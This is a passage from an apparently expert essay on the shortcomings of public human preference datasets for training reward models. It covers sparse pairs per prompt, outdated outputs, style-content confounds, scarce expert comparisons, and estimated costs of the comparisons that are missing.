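Laboratories' private data may look quite different, but outsiders can't audit it. Lambert notes that contracts with data vendors often forbid publication, and that as of 2026 no open model had come with all its human preference data and collection methods. LMSYS (2023), which created Chatbot Arena, cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on Llama 2's preference data, which it did not release. Arenas usually publish only some of their votes. Arena (formerly LMArena) has released its entire leaderboard history, but a leaderboard ranks models and doesn't show which answers people compared.

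### One pair per prompt

Most of these datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt, so ranking any other responses depends on features they share with the ones that were compared.

Some datasets have slightly more pairs per prompt. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* uses, has 10,461 pairs on 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) tests mainly on a mixture of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer data, with 22,561 pairs on 12,554 prompts, or 1.8 per prompt. That mixture contains two versions of UltraFeedback, so some of the extra pairs may be duplicates. Two pairs on the same prompt link three answers if they share one, and are otherwise unconnected.

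UltraFeedback's ratings support more comparisons than developers usually take from them. Each prompt has four rated answers, which make six possible pairs, but the usual recipe keeps only one, pairing the top answer with a random one of the other three. If there are no ties, the top answer is paired with the second-best only a third of the time. Developers could use the other pairs without paying for new labels, although all of them would depend on GPT-4's judgment.

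Arena data contain well-connected comparisons between chatbots, but not between individual answers. After each vote, LMArena samples two new models and gives each the winning answer as context for the visitor's next message. The next vote therefore compares answers to a different message. About 70% of votes are the first in their session.

Some preference datasets do include more than two answers per prompt. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* page describes a 2025 OpenAI release with four answers to each of 1,078 prompts and 18,384 evaluations by 1,012 people. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used prompts that already had two answers, mostly from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and added a third from a newer model such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1. People then ranked all three, which gives three pairwise comparisons per prompt instead of one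 and links older outputs to newer ones.

Many datasets also have too few judges per pair to estimate a margin. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required datasets with both pairwise comparisons and at least two independent judges per response, and found that many open datasets meet only one of these requirements.

Three to five judges rate each pair in HelpSteer3, but the dataset's processing removes some of their disagreement. Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings that agree most and drop the pair if those differ by more than 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. If four judges call one answer slightly better and the fifth calls the other slightly better, the three remaining ratings are unanimous, so an 80% vote share looks like 100%. The ratings still preserve some information about the margin because judges record how much better one answer is.

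### Old outputs and few strong pairs

These datasets stay in use long after newer models have overtaken the ones that wrote their answers. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) still draws its training pairs from Skywork 80K, HelpSteer3 and other public sources. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, used the same base model or very similar training data. Lambert adds that comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the same family as the model being trained. An old public dataset can't provide such answers for a new model.

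A stronger model can still learn from weak outputs, as the experiments with pairs from small Qwen models showed. But comparisons of weak outputs don't directly show which strong outputs people prefer, and the way developers build datasets makes comparisons between strong outputs rare.

HelpSteer3 probably contains few comparisons between its strongest models. Its pool of 17 models, ranging from Gemma 2B to Nemotron 4 340B, allows 136 pairings, and only 3 of these match two of the three strongest models. If all pairings were equally common, those 3 would make up 2.2% of the dataset, or about 890 of its 40,476 pairs. This is an estimate based on the size of the pool, not a count. Even the three strongest models are now over two years old.

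The gaps between paired answers also suggest that few pairs contain two excellent answers. In HelpSteer3's general, science and code sections, ratings cluster around "better" for one answer or the other, with fewer near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judges' supplier may have trained them to give firm verdicts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several datasets with a separate reward model and found wide score gaps between preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data. Neither result measures how good both answers were, so the shortage of excellent pairs remains an inference.

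Cleaning the data probably makes the shortage worse. Wang and colleagues leave ties out of reward-model training. Liu and colleagues' annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. These rules produce cleaner labels, but they tend to remove close contests between two excellent answers.

Filtering with existing models can also remove correct labels when those models are wrong. In the automatic stage of Skywork-Reward-V2, a pair could keep its label without further checks if the current reward model gave the labeled winner more than a 50% chance. A second filter kept a pair only if the output of a reward model trained on human-checked data matched the label, and so did that of either an AI judge or the current reward model. If the reward models wrongly penalize proposals for a trial, a correct vote for such a proposal looks like a labeling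 mistake, and the filter may discard or even reverse it.

This is also an inference, and the filter works well on ordinary data. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data had hardly improved the reward model. A check of the filter's decisions found 86% agreement on pairs it kept and 92% on pairs whose labels it reversed. But checks on ordinary pairs are weak evidence of how the filter handles rare merits that the reward models have never learned to score highly.

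### Tests on stronger and unfamiliar outputs

Reward models get less accurate when they score unfamiliar answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which a reward model was right 72.3% of the time on familiar kinds of prompts and answers, but its accuracy was highly sensitive to changes in the answers. Another study found that the implicit reward models produced by DPO generalized worse than ordinary ones to answers from a different policy, losing up to 7% in accuracy. The unfamiliar answers were not necessarily better than the familiar ones. Answers can differ in other ways, and the survey notes, for example, that Qwen models write longer reasoning than Llama models.

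Scores drop more on harder benchmarks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the earlier Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.1% on RewardBench but 62.9% on JudgeBench, which contains questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 95.1% on RewardBench and 70.2% on JudgeBench.

Better answers explain at most part of this drop, because the questions are also harder. RewardBench also has flaws that may make it easier. Wang and colleagues point out that its correct mathematics answers appear in a box while the incorrect ones follow the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can sometimes pick the correct answer from its format.

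The rubric experiments described earlier separate stronger from weaker answers more directly, and the first rubrics were much less accurate on the stronger ones. But GPT-4.1 wrote those rubrics from the prompts alone, so the result doesn't show what a reward model learned from a preference dataset.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. As reinforcement learning goes on, a policy's answers to a prompt become more alike, and the reward model often gives them nearly identical scores. The paper's method updates the reward model at every step using the policy's internal representations, and it raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2% to 8.0% compared with the same training without it. But the method labels each new pair by the reward model's own highest and lowest scores, so it can sharpen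 distinctions the model already makes without adding any human judgment about which strong answer is better.

Liu and colleagues got more encouraging results in best-of-N tests on difficult tasks with checkable answers. For nearly all their new reward models, performance kept improving as the number of candidates grew. A reward model trained on public preference pairs can therefore find good answers among many candidates, at least when answers are judged on correctness.

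A cleaner test would vary only the quality of the answers. Researchers could train a reward model on outputs from models released before a certain date, then have the same experts judge pairs from each later generation on the same prompts. They would also need to keep the quality gap within pairs the same across generations, because accuracy falls when two answers are closer in quality, however good both are.

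### Differences that come in bundles

Two answers from different models usually differ in length, formatting, tone and correctness. Liu and colleagues call today's preference data fundamentally flawed because they contain pairs of answers but ignore the difference between them. A reward model could still separate the effects of these traits if they appeared in varied combinations, but not if stronger models' answers were also always longer and more heavily formatted.

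RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style separately from content, measures one result of this. The two responses in each pair differ only slightly in content, often by a few words that introduce a mistake. The table gives the percentage of pairs each reward model ranked correctly in Liu and colleagues' tests.

| Reward model | Style favors the better answer | Styles match | Style favors the worse answer |
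|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

When style and content conflict, the first model does worse than chance. The third does far better with a much smaller base model, so relabeling and selecting existing pairs can remove most of this error. But researchers already knew to test whether models confuse style with content. Success on that test doesn't show that the data separate, say, sound reasoning from a confident tone.

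Pooling datasets can also make it hard to separate differences in the answers from differences in the users who asked for them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared conversations in which users made factual or other claims, drawn from three datasets. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users classed as low in openness, and the validity of users' claims also differed considerably between datasets. If people in two datasets prefer different answers, the cause may therefore be the answers, the users or the judges.

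Pairs that differ in only one respect avoid these problems. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* also uses a set of code pairs, each containing a working program and a copy with a bug inserted. The dataset's creators removed clues such as comments about the error, so that style wouldn't reveal the better version.

Pairs that differ in only one respect are harder to make for ordinary writing. Lambert prompts a model for a short poem about a goldfish, once with the instruction to start every sentence with the letter g and once without it. The poems are meant to differ only in whether they follow the instruction. But Lambert finds the second poem worse in general, so a preference for the first could reflect either its overall quality or the fact that it follows the instruction.

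### Human work, long tasks and expert fields

Public datasets rarely compare the best human work with the best model work. SHP, the dataset of Reddit comments, compares human writing with other human writing. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that SHP's labels come from readers' votes, and that the preferred comment got the higher score despite appearing later. HH-RLHF compares model outputs with each other. Combining the two datasets gives hundreds of thousands of comparisons but none between a person's answer and a model's, so only shared features link the two groups.

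Studies such as GDPval compare professionals' work with models' work, but mainly to evaluate models. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a training dataset in Arabic and English that pairs answers written or approved by experts with model answers the experts rejected. The dataset always labels the expert's choice as better, so it can't show when a model's answer is better than an expert's.

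A language model also edited the finished expert answers to correct grammar, formatting and style. If the rejected answers didn't go through the same step, a reward model could learn to recognize the editing. Nobody has shown that it does, but scoring an edited and an unedited copy of the same answer would be an easy test.

Long and specialized work is also scarce. In SynPref-40M, information seeking and coding make up 73% of prompts, while creative writing accounts for 4.1%, planning for 0.62% and data analysis for 0.44%. HelpSteer3 is more specialized, with 12.2% science and engineering and 21.9% code, and its judges in those fields needed a relevant degree or work experience. But its average answer is 1,695 characters long, or roughly 300 words.

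The same gap appears in judging time. Liu and colleagues' annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, while GDPval's professionals needed over an hour. Public data contain few direct votes on whether a long report stays consistent or an analysis answers the client's actual question. These datasets don't measure how much this harms a reward model's scores for long work.

### The missing comparisons

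Liu and colleagues estimate that each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Some annotators were authors who worked unpaid, so a commercial price could be higher. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and takes an hour per comparison. Estimating the reward difference between two nearly equal outputs with a standard error of 0.25 takes 64 labels, which would cost about $6 to $45 for short answers and $6,400 for expert work.

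The table uses these prices. The costs cover judging only, unless it says otherwise.

| Missing comparison | What it would identify | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| every pair among three answers to one prompt | their order without relying on shared features, and any circular preferences | $0.30 to $2.10 for one vote on each pair |
| the same pair, judged by many people | the vote share, and so the margin | $6 to $45 for 64 votes |
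| two excellent answers from the current policy | reward differences above the best demonstration | $6 to $45 per pair, with new pairs after each round of training |
| an answer and a copy with one change | the weight on that feature | $6 to $45 for 64 votes, which can cover 64 prompts, plus the cost of checking the edits |
| a good answer and versions that take one merit too far | where more of a feature stops helping | $6 to $45 for each level tested |
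| the best answer in an old dataset and a current model's answer | how far new outputs are above old ones | about 350 votes, or $35 to $250, if the new answer leads by 3 |
| an expert's best work and a model's best work, without showing which is which | the reward difference between human and model work | $700 for seven hours of expert work, plus $100 per vote |
| two long pieces of expert-level model work | whether weights learned from short answers hold for long ones | $100 per vote, or $6,400 per pair |

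Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data small. At these prices, it would pay for at least 700,000 judgments of short answers, but only 5,000 expert judgments of long work. With 64 votes on each pair, the expert judgments would cover 78 pairs. Collecting one vote on each of 5,000 pairs would cover far more tasks, but the reward model would again have to rely on shared features to combine the votes.
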